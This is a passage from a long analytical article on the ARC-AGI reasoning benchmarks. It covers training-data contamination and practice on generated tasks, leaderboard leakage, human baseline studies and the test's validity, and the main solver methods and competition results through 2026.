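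This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material and that the model recognised the format, but not that it had memorised any particular solution, since the colour code appears in every public task viewer and in many discussions of the test. The colour names don't help find a rule. Recognising the format could, because a solver that recognises it can infer that the digits are labels rather than quantities, and that the rule probably involves shapes, symmetry or counting. People can infer the first of these from the coloured display.

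### Practice on similar tasks

Developers can produce practice material by making more examples of existing rules or by inventing new rules. RE-ARC, by Michael Hodel, reproduces the 400 public training tasks as programs that generate unlimited new examples of each one. ARC-GEN, a later generator, covers the same 400 tasks and is designed to imitate the original grids more closely. Either can produce thousands of examples for a task that came with three demonstrations. For new rules, developers can use a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks released in 2024 by a research group that included Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis.

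Reasoning models can now do much of this work themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop in which a model invents tasks, solves them and has its solutions checked automatically. The model's developers then train it on the reasoning it produced and repeat the process, which can yield millions of tasks.

An invented example shows why this can help with tasks that nobody outside the organisation has seen. Suppose there are 50 basic operations, such as "mirror" or "fill the enclosed area", and every ARC rule is a sequence of them. A developer generates 400,000 tasks at random.

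| Operations per rule | Possible rules | Average practice tasks per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 160 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6,250,000 | 0.064 |

If hidden tasks combine two operations, the system has practised almost every possible rule many times, so it has little left to work out even though the grids are new. With four operations, it has met only about 6% of the possible rules and has to combine familiar operations in new ways. ARC-AGI-2 tasks generally combine more rules than those of the first version, which should make them harder to cover with practice tasks, though a larger practice set could compensate.

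Chollet and colleagues call this problem knowledge overfitting. They regard reasoning models as real progress because these models can adapt to tasks some distance from what they were trained on. But a model trained on a great deal of public material may not have to adapt much if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. The researchers believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, and say they cannot measure how much it raises scores. The Gemini incident supports only part of this claim, since it shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data but not that it had been trained on many imitation tasks.

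The competitions provide firmer evidence because prize-winners have to publish their methods. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia called NVARC, made heavy use of generated data and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches to ARC in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and concluded that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of generated examples. They also note that larger models score higher within each version of the test, but cannot determine whether this reflects better reasoning or contamination and optimisation for the benchmark.

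A new version of the test provides a partial check on memorisation. The system that won the 2024 competition scored 56% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2. One would expect such a drop if its training had covered the rules typical of the first version. But ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from practice.

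For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers tried to prevent knowledge overfitting by making the private games different from the public ones. They released only 25 games and withheld 110, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one. They also tried to avoid similarities with existing video games. Even so, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games of 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Close imitation of the 25 public games is unlikely to explain such scores, but the scores alone cannot rule out a contribution from training on a wide variety of invented games.

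### Tuning, and what leaks through a leaderboard

Developers can also adapt a system to ARC without training it on ARC-like tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an openly available language model. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another component inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the permitted hardware and gave some versions further training. The best submission scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices. The score reflects human work aimed at this test as well as the model's ability, although Frieder, unlike Evans, did not program in a method for solving a known type of puzzle.

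To find out how well such work carries over, ARC Prize hired researchers to build software around existing models using three public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the software on the full public set. In a variant of one game, the software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, while in another game the score stayed at 0%. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, neither game was among the original three, so the gains seem to carry over unevenly.

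The official leaderboard is mainly for general-purpose commercial models. ARC Prize requires the company behind such a model to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push the company towards general ability and away from overfitting to one test. This protection is limited, because some companies also have a reason to do well on ARC in particular. In 2025, four large AI companies published ARC scores with their new models.

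Scores can leak information about hidden tasks. An entrant could submit the same program with and without a routine for mirror-image puzzles, and the difference between the scores would suggest how many hidden tasks involve mirror images. Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks between 2020 and 2024.

Even without such detective work, picking the best of many scores exaggerates ability. Suppose that 1,000 independent entries each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and that there are 100 hidden tasks:

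```
standard deviation    =  √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5)  =  5 tasks  =  5 points

best of 1,000 entries ≈  50 + 3.24 × 5  ≈  66%
```

Suppose 1,000 equally good entries each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 hidden tasks. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 16 points here. The best entry would therefore score about 66%, but would probably score about 50% on fresh tasks. With 10,000 entries, the best score would be about 69%. With 1,000 entries and 400 hidden tasks, it would be about 58%.

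This example overstates the effect in a real competition. Entries often share code, so they are not independent, and they don't have an even chance of solving most tasks. If every entry solved the same 45 easy tasks, failed the same 45 hard ones and had an even chance on the other 10, the best of 1,000 would score 54% or 55%.

Because the organisers introduced the semi-private set only in mid-2024, it allows a rough check on whether luck or leaked information inflated scores on the heavily used private set. The 2024 prize-winners scored 53.5% on the private tasks and 56% on the semi-private ones, while the 2020 winner scored about 20% and 17%. Neither difference is larger than chance would produce. If the private scores had been inflated by 15 points, both systems should have done much worse on the semi-private tasks.

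In 2025 ARC Prize changed the live leaderboard to show scores on the semi-private tasks. The organisers now report scores on the private tasks only once, after the competition closes, so entrants can no longer adjust their programs in response to them. With many entries, the best final score may still be partly due to luck.

### Whether practice on the public tasks is fair

This question drew wide attention in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 achieved a record score after training that included public ARC tasks. Defenders of such training can point out that the organisers published the tasks for this purpose. Chollet suggested in 2019 that developers could use the training set to familiarise a program with core knowledge, and the designers of ARC-AGI-2 say their public training set is intended for training models. People come to the test with years of experience of objects and space, but a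 program may have none, and without practice it could fail because it lacks the prior knowledge that ARC requires. The hidden tasks also follow different rules from the public ones, so a system that learns from the public tasks and then solves the hidden ones has generalised.

The objection to practice is that it changes what a score means. An IQ score is hard to interpret if the test-taker has practised heavily, and the human results on ARC come from people without special training. Practice would lower a system's rating under Chollet's formula, but not its ARC score. He also wrote that a good test should be impossible to practise for. *ARC-AGI-3* applies this principle to the new games. It compares a fair test to one taken by a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, and says that the official results should focus on systems without special preparation.

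The amount of practice a system has had seems to matter more than whether it has had any. If the public tasks serve only to teach the priors, a few hundred should be enough, and further practice should add little. Chollet did not expect practice on the training set to improve people's scores at all, though he said this needed testing. A system that keeps improving over hundreds of thousands of generated tasks is probably also learning which rules puzzle designers tend to use. A neural network might instead need that many examples just to acquire the priors, but such slow learning would itself be a sign of lower intelligence by Chollet's definition.

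Training on the 400 public tasks looks like reasonable preparation, but training on 400,000 imitations of them largely defeats the purpose of the test, even if no hidden task is among them. An ARC score doesn't show which kind of training a system had, so anyone interpreting the score needs to know how the developers trained the system.

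## How people do on the puzzles, and what that says about the test

ARC's designers describe its tasks as easy for people and hard for machines, but at first they had tested very few people. Chollet reported in 2019 that three people with high IQs had taken the test without communicating, and that every task was solved by at least one of them. He gave no individual scores and hoped to test a larger sample later.

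Chollet and colleagues report that two people also tried the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98% and together solving every task. The organisers have published nothing else about these two people. Their results show that the private tasks can be solved, but not how well people in general would do. Even so, *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about a different reasoning test, gives 98% as the success rate of "human participants" on ARC-AGI-1.

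### Crowd workers on the first version

Psychologists at New York University ran the first larger studies. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, used 40 of the public training tasks. Participants got 83.8% right on average, and every task was solved by at least one person.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) covered all 800 public tasks. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and gave most of them five random tasks from either the training set or the evaluation set. Participants first had to complete a practice task and pass a quiz on the instructions. They then had three attempts at each task, as under the 2019 rules. They earned $10 and could earn a $1 bonus for solving and describing one randomly chosen task. On average, ten to twelve people saw each task.

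| Attempts allowed | Average on training tasks | Average on evaluation tasks | Evaluation tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Later accounts give H-ARC's average as either 64% or 77%. The 64% is for the evaluation tasks, and the 77% probably comes from the training tasks, where LeGris and colleagues put the true average between 73.3% and 77.2%. They give ranges because many participants dropped out, including about a quarter of those who had evaluation tasks. Counting every task the dropouts skipped as failed gives an evaluation average of 55.9%, and counting them all as solved gives 68.9%.

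Machines get two attempts, so their scores on the public evaluation tasks are best compared with what crowd workers score in two attempts, which is about 60%. Crowd workers might do somewhat worse on the hidden tasks, which seem to be harder.

Participants also differed widely from one another. On the evaluation tasks, 33.8% solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had a 64% chance of solving each task, about 11% would solve all five of theirs and fewer than 1% would solve none. Dropouts explain part of this difference, since someone who fails one task and leaves has solved none, but some participants were clearly much better at the puzzles than others, or tried much harder. LeGris and colleagues stress that their averages describe internet workers paid at a particular rate and would probably change with different incentives.

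### The study behind the second version

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people in a conference room between November 2024 and May 2025. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants were paid $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task they solved. They varied in occupation and in experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles.

They made 13,405 attempts at test pairs and solved 62%. The researchers counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a test pair for more than five seconds, so the failures include times when people glanced at a puzzle and moved on. The pay encouraged this. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone with limited time who earns $5 per solution does best by skipping the hard tasks. The same people would therefore probably have scored higher than 62% if they had worked at every task until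 they solved it or got stuck.

The researchers then discarded tasks that had proved too hard. A task could stay only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts. Several different figures for human performance on ARC-AGI-2 have come out of this study:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the tasks kept that at least two people solved |
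| 75% | Success rate averaged over tasks |
| 66% | Share of attempts at test pairs that succeeded, apparently after the selection |
| 62% | Share of attempts that succeeded, including those on rejected candidates |
| 60% | Average announced at the launch |
| 53% or lower | Outside estimate for the semi-private tasks |

The 60% figure appears in Johnivan's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (2025). The lowest figure comes from the LessWrong post, whose author read off a chart that, of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private task, an average of about 4.8 solved it. The 75% figure is higher, probably because it includes the many public training tasks, which are easier. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives 66% as a person's chance of solving a randomly chosen ARC-AGI-2 task. This may be about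 right for the whole collection but is probably too high for the hidden tasks, which are the ones used to score machines.

ARC-AGI-2 is meant to be harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, but the published times don't show how much harder, because the studies measured time differently. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, a tenfold difference. But Chollet and colleagues measured an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, and the crowd workers in H-ARC took more than four minutes per attempt even on the training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Some of the H-ARC time went on drawing the answer, and people working at home may have taken breaks.

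### What "humans score 100%" means

On a web page about the ARC-AGI-2 study, Chollet and colleagues use the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". This is true if it means that for every task there are people who can solve it. But readers could easily take it to mean that a person who takes the test gets everything right, and there is no record of anyone doing that on the hidden tasks.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two claims can be. Suppose ten people try each task and each of them has an even chance of solving it. The task fails the two-person rule only if nobody solves it or exactly one person does:

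```
chance that fewer than two of ten succeed  =  (1 + 10) / 2^10  =  11 / 1024  ≈  1%
```

About 99% of the tasks pass, and the organisers throw out the rest. Each task now in the test has been solved by at least two people, although the average person solves only about half of the tasks.

The rule also lets some very hard tasks through by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a certain kind of task, and nine people try each one, about 26% of such tasks will still have at least two solvers. The LessWrong post makes this point and notes that more than 300 candidate tasks failed the rule, which suggests that many tasks in the pool were near the borderline.

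According to the same post, the official leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The first number is one person's score on 100 tasks, and the second follows from the selection rule. Together they give the impression that people find ARC-AGI-2 slightly easier. They also distort the comparison with machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which is about half the listed human score but roughly level with the average participant by the post's estimate.

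One could pool machines' results in the same way. In the 2020 competition, the best single entry solved about 20% of the private tasks, but the teams together solved 49%, counting every task that at least one team solved. Nobody would report 49% as the score of a typical program. The pooled human figure is useful for showing that a task can be solved. To find out whether a system does better than most people, one needs the average human score. The two early testers are a better guide to how very able people do, at least on ARC-AGI-1.

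Ambiguous tasks could also lower people's scores. The LessWrong post considers whether some ARC-AGI-2 tasks have two or three equally good answers, so that a solver needs luck to guess which one the designer chose. Because solvers get two guesses, a careful solver can still get full credit on a task with two good answers, but would lose a third of a point on average on a task with three. If every task had three good answers, no system could expect to score much above 67%. The best 2026 competition entry scored 91.25% on the private tasks, which would be hard to reach if many more than a quarter of them had three good answers. Difficulty is therefore more likely than ambiguity to explain most of the human failures.

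### How people explore, err and revise

H-ARC gave each person too few tasks to show whether people improve with practice. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, studied this with CogARC, a set of 75 ARC training tasks with little overlap in their rules. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited through a university job board worked under supervision by video call and solved 89.5% of the tasks within three attempts. In the second, 220 online workers solved 80.1%, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. The researchers excluded anyone who solved ten tasks or fewer, which raised the second average somewhat.

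As the online session went on, people started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. This fits Chollet's expectation that practice would not improve people's scores, but fatigue from two hours of puzzles could have cancelled out a small benefit from practice.

Difficulty depended mainly on the rule. On tasks whose rules the researchers had rated as more complex, people did worse and looked at the examples for longer before starting to draw. The size of the grid and the number of colours made no detectable difference. This is reassuring for a test of reasoning, since it suggests that people fail because they haven't found the rule rather than because the drawing is laborious.

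Different people often made the same mistakes. In one task, solvers had to turn every connected group of fewer than three cells of one colour green, and two particular wrong grids came up often. In another, which was to complete a rotating pattern, 54 people submitted the right answer first, but three wrong answers were together more common. Some people went straight to a wrong answer, while others started over partway through and still ended up with it. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations in such tasks supported an alternative rule that many people found natural. This suggests that people also tend to arrive at the same unintended rules.

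Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ARCTraj*, recorded more than 10,000 attempts at the 400 training tasks, step by step. Their on-screen editor let people move, rotate or flip a whole shape at once. Of the intermediate grids that people produced, 43.7% turned up in more than one attempt, compared with 11.4% in H-ARC. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people share ways of thinking about the puzzles. But an editor with commands for whole shapes leaves fewer possible grids between start and finish than one in which people mostly colour cells, so much of the difference may come from the software. (They also give the number of participants as more than 300 in one place and about 100 in another.)

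In H-ARC, a second attempt raised the number of correct answers people gave by 21% on the training tasks and 26% on the evaluation tasks. The gain was 7% and 9% for the two language-model programs that LeGris and colleagues used as a comparison. They conclude that people are better than the programs at correcting themselves, which may well have been true of the models of 2024. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because people learned that their first answer was wrong before trying again, whereas an ARC program normally submits both answers together.

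### Whether ARC measures fluid intelligence in people

A test's validity is the degree to which it measures and predicts what it is said to. Psychologists usually investigate it by giving many people the test along with established tests of the same ability, and by checking whether high scorers also do well at relevant things outside the test. If ARC measures fluid intelligence, people who do well on it should also tend to do well on Raven's matrices.

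Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC's validity had not been established and called for large statistical studies of people. No published study appears to have correlated people's ARC scores with their scores on Raven's matrices or any other established test of fluid intelligence yet. The claim that ARC measures fluid intelligence in people therefore rests on the test's design and on indirect evidence.

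Some indirect evidence is favourable. The tasks look like those in accepted tests, they get harder as the rule gets more complex, and practice doesn't seem to help. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, participants' self-reported occupation, mathematical background, programming skill and aptitude for puzzles had no clear relationship with how well they did. Chollet and colleagues take this to mean that the tasks draw on general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. But if they do, one would expect people who describe themselves as good at puzzles to do somewhat better. Self-descriptions are a crude measure, so the lack of a relationship is weak evidence either way.

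The missing study would be practical to run. It would need ARC scores that are reliable, meaning that they reflect differences between people more than luck. A score based on five tasks, as in H-ARC, can easily be 20 points too high or too low by chance. CogARC does much better. Its online participants worked through 58 tasks on average, and their scores had a standard deviation of 16.6 points:

```
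spread from luck alone      ≈  √(0.8 × 0.2 / 58)     ≈  5.2 points

share of variance not luck  ≈  1 − (5.2² / 16.6²)    ≈  0.9
```

About nine tenths of the variation in CogARC scores seems to come from real differences between people, though some of these may be differences in effort. Adding a standard matrices test to an experiment like CogARC would show whether the same people do well on both.

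### Whether a test for people works for machines

Even if ARC measures fluid intelligence in people, it might not do so in machines. Many intelligence tests for people include repeating back a string of digits. People who can repeat long strings also tend to do better on the other parts of the test, so a psychologist can use the exercise to infer something about their other abilities. A tape recorder can repeat any string perfectly, but that isn't evidence that it can reason. The inference works for people because they all repeat digits using much the same mental processes, which they also use for other tasks.

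The same could be true of ARC if machines reach the right grid by a different route from people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) objects that most AI studies report only how many answers were right and assume that this is a good guide to the underlying ability. A person who solves an ARC task has usually noticed some objects and a relation between them. A program could find the answer by testing millions of combinations of operations or by drawing on practice with thousands of similar tasks.

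H-ARC contains some evidence that different things were hard for people and for the language models of 2024. Nearly everyone solved one evaluation task within two attempts, but neither of the programs that LeGris and colleagues examined solved it. On average, both people's and programs' wrong grids differed from the correct one in about 19% of cells, while people's wrong grids differed from the programs' in about 25%. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and programs make substantially different errors. That may be right, but they don't report how much two people's wrong grids typically differ, so it is hard to tell whether 25% is a lot.

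Defenders of the comparison reply that machines and people at least face the same task. Vahdati and colleagues write that ARC allows a comparison "on equal footing" because it relies on a few basic priors. ARC Prize makes a similar argument about the interactive third version in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, writing of people and machines that "neither had an informational advantage". This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the test is unfair. A correct grid is correct however the solver found it, and a machine's method can differ from a person's without being worse. If a machine can solve unfamiliar puzzles that people need intelligence to solve, that is worth knowing about the machine.

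People and language models do only roughly the same task, however, because a model usually gets digits instead of a picture and may have trained on many ARC-like puzzles. Chollet's argument for applying conclusions about people to machines assumed that an ARC solver would start from the same priors as a person, and so would be useful across a similar range of tasks. That assumption is doubtful for language models.

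Giving people and machines the same task also justifies comparing their scores only on that task. Treating a machine's score as a measure of fluid intelligence would require evidence from machines, such as a finding that systems with higher ARC scores also do better on other kinds of unfamiliar problem. A correlation between people's scores on ARC and on Raven's matrices could not establish what ARC measures in machines.

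## Solvers built for the puzzles: program search and training on each puzzle

Whether a machine with a high ARC score can also handle other unfamiliar problems depends partly on how it solves the puzzles. Many of the systems tested can only solve ARC puzzles, because their developers built them for the ARC competitions. Most of these competitions took place on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and had strict limits on hardware and time. In 2025, a program had twelve hours on four graphics chips to attempt 240 tasks, an average of three minutes per task.

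### Searching with hand-written commands

A competitor known as icecuber won the first competition, in 2020, with brute-force program search. In this method, the developer first writes a small programming language whose commands perform the kinds of operations ARC rules involve, such as mirroring a grid or filling an enclosed area. The solver then runs every sequence of these commands, up to some length, on the demonstration inputs. It keeps the programs that reproduce all the demonstration outputs, runs them on the test input and submits the results.

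Program search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows very fast with their length. The figures below are for an invented language of 100 commands and a computer that checks a million programs per second.

| Commands per program | Possible programs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
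| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 8 | 10^16 | 317 years |

Program search benefits a lot from a better language and very little from a faster computer. If the developer adds one command that replaces three, a six-command program shrinks to four commands, and the search takes minutes instead of days. According to Chollet and colleagues, most of the progress in the years after 2020 came from better languages, notably one by Michael Hodel. Much of the insight in such a solver therefore comes from the person who chose the commands.

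Icecuber's entry solved 20% of the private tasks, and the best single entry of this kind, by Agnis Liukis, later reached 40%. Brute-force search also accounted for nearly all of the 49% of tasks that the 2020 teams collectively solved, so Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 carries no useful information about progress towards general intelligence. No deep learning entry scored above 1% in 2020.

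### Language models that write the programs

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-written commands with Python, a general-purpose programming language. There are too many possible Python programs to try them all, so Greenblatt had GPT-4o write a few thousand candidates for each task and ran each one on the demonstrations. GPT-4o then debugged the most promising failures, and the programs that did best on the demonstrations produced the answers.

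This method scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, while GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly for the output grid. The model was the same, so the difference came from having many guesses and a way to check them. If each program has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, then:

```
chance that at least one of n programs is right  =  1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 1 in 1,000,       n = 5,000   →   99.3%
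p = 1 in 1,000,000,   n = 5,000   →    0.5%
```

A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore solve most tasks of a certain difficulty but almost none of the harder ones. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's approach would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. They argued that such a system's score means little unless its computing budget is also given, since any search does better with more computing.

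SOAR, a 2025 system by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, is designed to improve the guesses rather than generate more of them. A language model writes and repairs programs as in Greenblatt's method, then trains on its own attempts before the next round. Failed attempts are also useful for training, because a program that produces the wrong outputs is a correct solution to a different puzzle with those outputs. SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1 using openly available models, without hand-written commands or a collection of human solutions.

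### Training on the puzzle itself

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but test-time training changes them again for every puzzle. The MindsAI team, led by Jack Cole, pioneered this on ARC in 2023, and by the end of 2024 most of the leading entries used it. Details vary, but a typical system handles a task with three demonstration pairs as follows.

1. It hides the output of one pair and uses the other two as demonstrations. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
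2. It makes altered copies of these puzzles by rotating or mirroring all the grids in the same way, or by exchanging colours consistently.
3. It trains briefly on the copies, often adjusting only a small set of added weights.
4. It predicts the output for several altered versions of the real test input, reverses the alterations and chooses the answer that comes up most consistently.
5. It discards the changes to its weights and moves on to the next task.

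The copies make up for the shortage of examples. Three practice puzzles, each with two orders for the remaining demonstrations and eight orientations, give 48 versions. Shuffling the nine non-background colours multiplies that by 362,880, to more than 17 million. A system uses a small sample of these.

The vote helps because a model that has found the rule should give the same answer whichever way up the puzzle is, whereas careless mistakes tend to vary. It does not protect against an unintended rule that the model applies consistently. The copies also depend on the developers' knowledge that an ARC puzzle remains valid when rotated or recoloured, which in Chollet's terms is a prior they have built in.

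MindsAI raised its score on the private tasks from 33% in 2023 to 55.5% in 2024, but could not claim a prize because it did not release its code. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. Akyürek's team reached 53% on the public evaluation tasks with a model of 8 billion weights. By contrast, Chollet and colleagues knew of no system with fixed weights that scored above 11% by predicting grids directly. They took this as evidence that a network must adapt to each task in some way. Reasoning models have since done well with fixed weights, though one can see their long chains of intermediate steps as another way of adapting.

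### Induction and transduction

Program search and test-time training illustrate two general approaches to ARC, induction and transduction. Induction means finding a rule that turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs and applying it to the test input. Transduction means predicting the test output directly from the demonstrations, without stating a rule. In the mirror puzzle from the first section, an inductive solver writes a program that reverses each row, then runs it on 1 2 3 4 5. A transductive solver predicts 5 4 3 2 1 directly.

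An inductive solver can check its rule against the demonstrations before it answers, and people can read the program to see whether it expresses the intended rule. A transductive solver has no rule to check, so such systems resort to voting, and people can inspect only the output grid.

Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same practice puzzles, once to write programs and once to predict grids directly. The two versions solved different tasks. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and for rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction worked better when the rule depended on a looser visual impression. Their paper won the top paper award in the 2024 competition.

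The finding is useful in practice because a solver has two attempts and can use one for each approach. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best entries using either approach alone scored about 40%. Two such solvers would together solve 64% of tasks if their successes were independent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), but no more than either alone if they solved the same tasks.

If all ARC tasks required the same ability, two equally trained networks should find roughly the same tasks easy. They did not, which suggests that ARC tests at least two skills and that two systems with the same score may be good at different things.

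### Small networks with no language training

Some solvers contain no language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has about 7 million weights, compared with billions in a typical language model. It starts with a rough answer and a block of numbers that serves as working notes. It updates the notes several times from the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves, then uses them to revise the answer. It repeats this process for up to 16 rounds and outputs the last answer. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

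The Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had two networks that ran at different speeds, a design inspired by the brain. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that this hierarchy made little difference and that much of the performance came from repeatedly revising answers. The Tiny Recursive Model supports this conclusion, since it also revises its answers repeatedly but uses a single network.

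Such networks are very cheap. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training one from scratch in an hour and a half. Vakde trained it on the demonstration pairs of both the training and evaluation tasks, with the test outputs hidden. It learned a separate identifying code for each puzzle, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without more training. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In conference slides about another network with 7 million weights, Xinwang Chen and colleagues (2026) list counting, comparison and multi-step rules as the main remaining failures.

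CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes further and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It has only 76,000 weights, which start out random, and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. The method relies on the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. In the mirror puzzle, listing the 18 cells of the three demonstration outputs one by one takes about 60 bits, at 3.3 bits per digit. Someone who already has the inputs can replace the list with "mirror each grid", which is shorter if the language for describing rules is suitable. CompressARC adjusts its weights to make its description of the whole puzzle as short as possible, then reads the missing output from that description.

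CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, 34% of the easier training tasks and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These results count against the idea that ARC measures generalisation as Chollet defines it, because his formula gives no credit for tasks that can be solved by the shortest rule that fits the examples. The results suggest that a fifth or more of ARC-AGI-1 tasks are close to this kind, at least for a network whose design already favours rules about symmetry and shape.

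### How ARC-AGI-2 resists search

One of the main aims of ARC-AGI-2 was to make the tasks harder for brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues did this mostly by combining rules. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, shapes stack up on one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outlines determines which side. A third contains a key of coloured rectangles with holes in them, and each shape elsewhere takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In other tasks, the position of each object depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver has to carry out every step.

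In the invented language above, lengthening a program from four commands to eight increases the search time from less than two minutes to 317 years. Icecuber's program scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6%, or about two tasks out of 120, on those of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues regard any score below 5% as noise.

Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports that two people spent about three months extending SOAR's approach, in which a language model writes the programs, to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67%. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, argues that Python is a poor fit for many of ARC-AGI-2's rules because they depend on context and on recognising loosely defined patterns, which makes the code long and fragile. Berman's system therefore writes its rules in English. One model drafts instructions, another follows them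 on the demonstration inputs, and the system revises the best instructions.

Eric Pang kept Python but had the system save useful functions in a library and reuse them on later tasks. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Pang's scored 77.1% and 26.0%. Because the results are so close, Python itself can't have been the main obstacle, and the quality of the guesses probably mattered more.

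Program search without a neural network can also solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that searches for rules that compress the demonstrations. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Some of this score may reflect familiarity with the public tasks, but AlexNot also seems to help on hidden ones. Combined with the winning entry from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

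### The competitions up to 2026

| Year | Test | Entrant | Score on private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber | 20% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI | 33% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI (no prize) | 55.5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | 91.25% |

The 2025 winner, NVARC, combined the ARChitects' kind of test-time training with parts of the Tiny Recursive Model. Its main component was a language model with 4 billion weights, according to NVIDIA, and it cost about 20 cents per task to run. Other entrants used even smaller models and compensated by training them on many tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which comes from a team of entrants despite its title, describes generating 2.3 million ARC-like tasks to train a model with 200 million weights.

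A year later the top score had nearly quadrupled. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, took first place on ARC-AGI-2 in the results of 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are public and run offline. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The two contests drew 8,466 teams. ARC Prize had already announced that this would be the last official competition to use ARC-AGI-2.

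Better general-purpose models probably account for much of this jump. Frieder fitted a language model with 176 billion weights onto the same kind of hardware that NVARC had used for a model with 4 billion. Engineering helped too, but no open model this capable was available in 2025. Much smaller systems still score far lower. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the leaderboard, and *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% for a solver with 48 million.

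### What a middling score can hide

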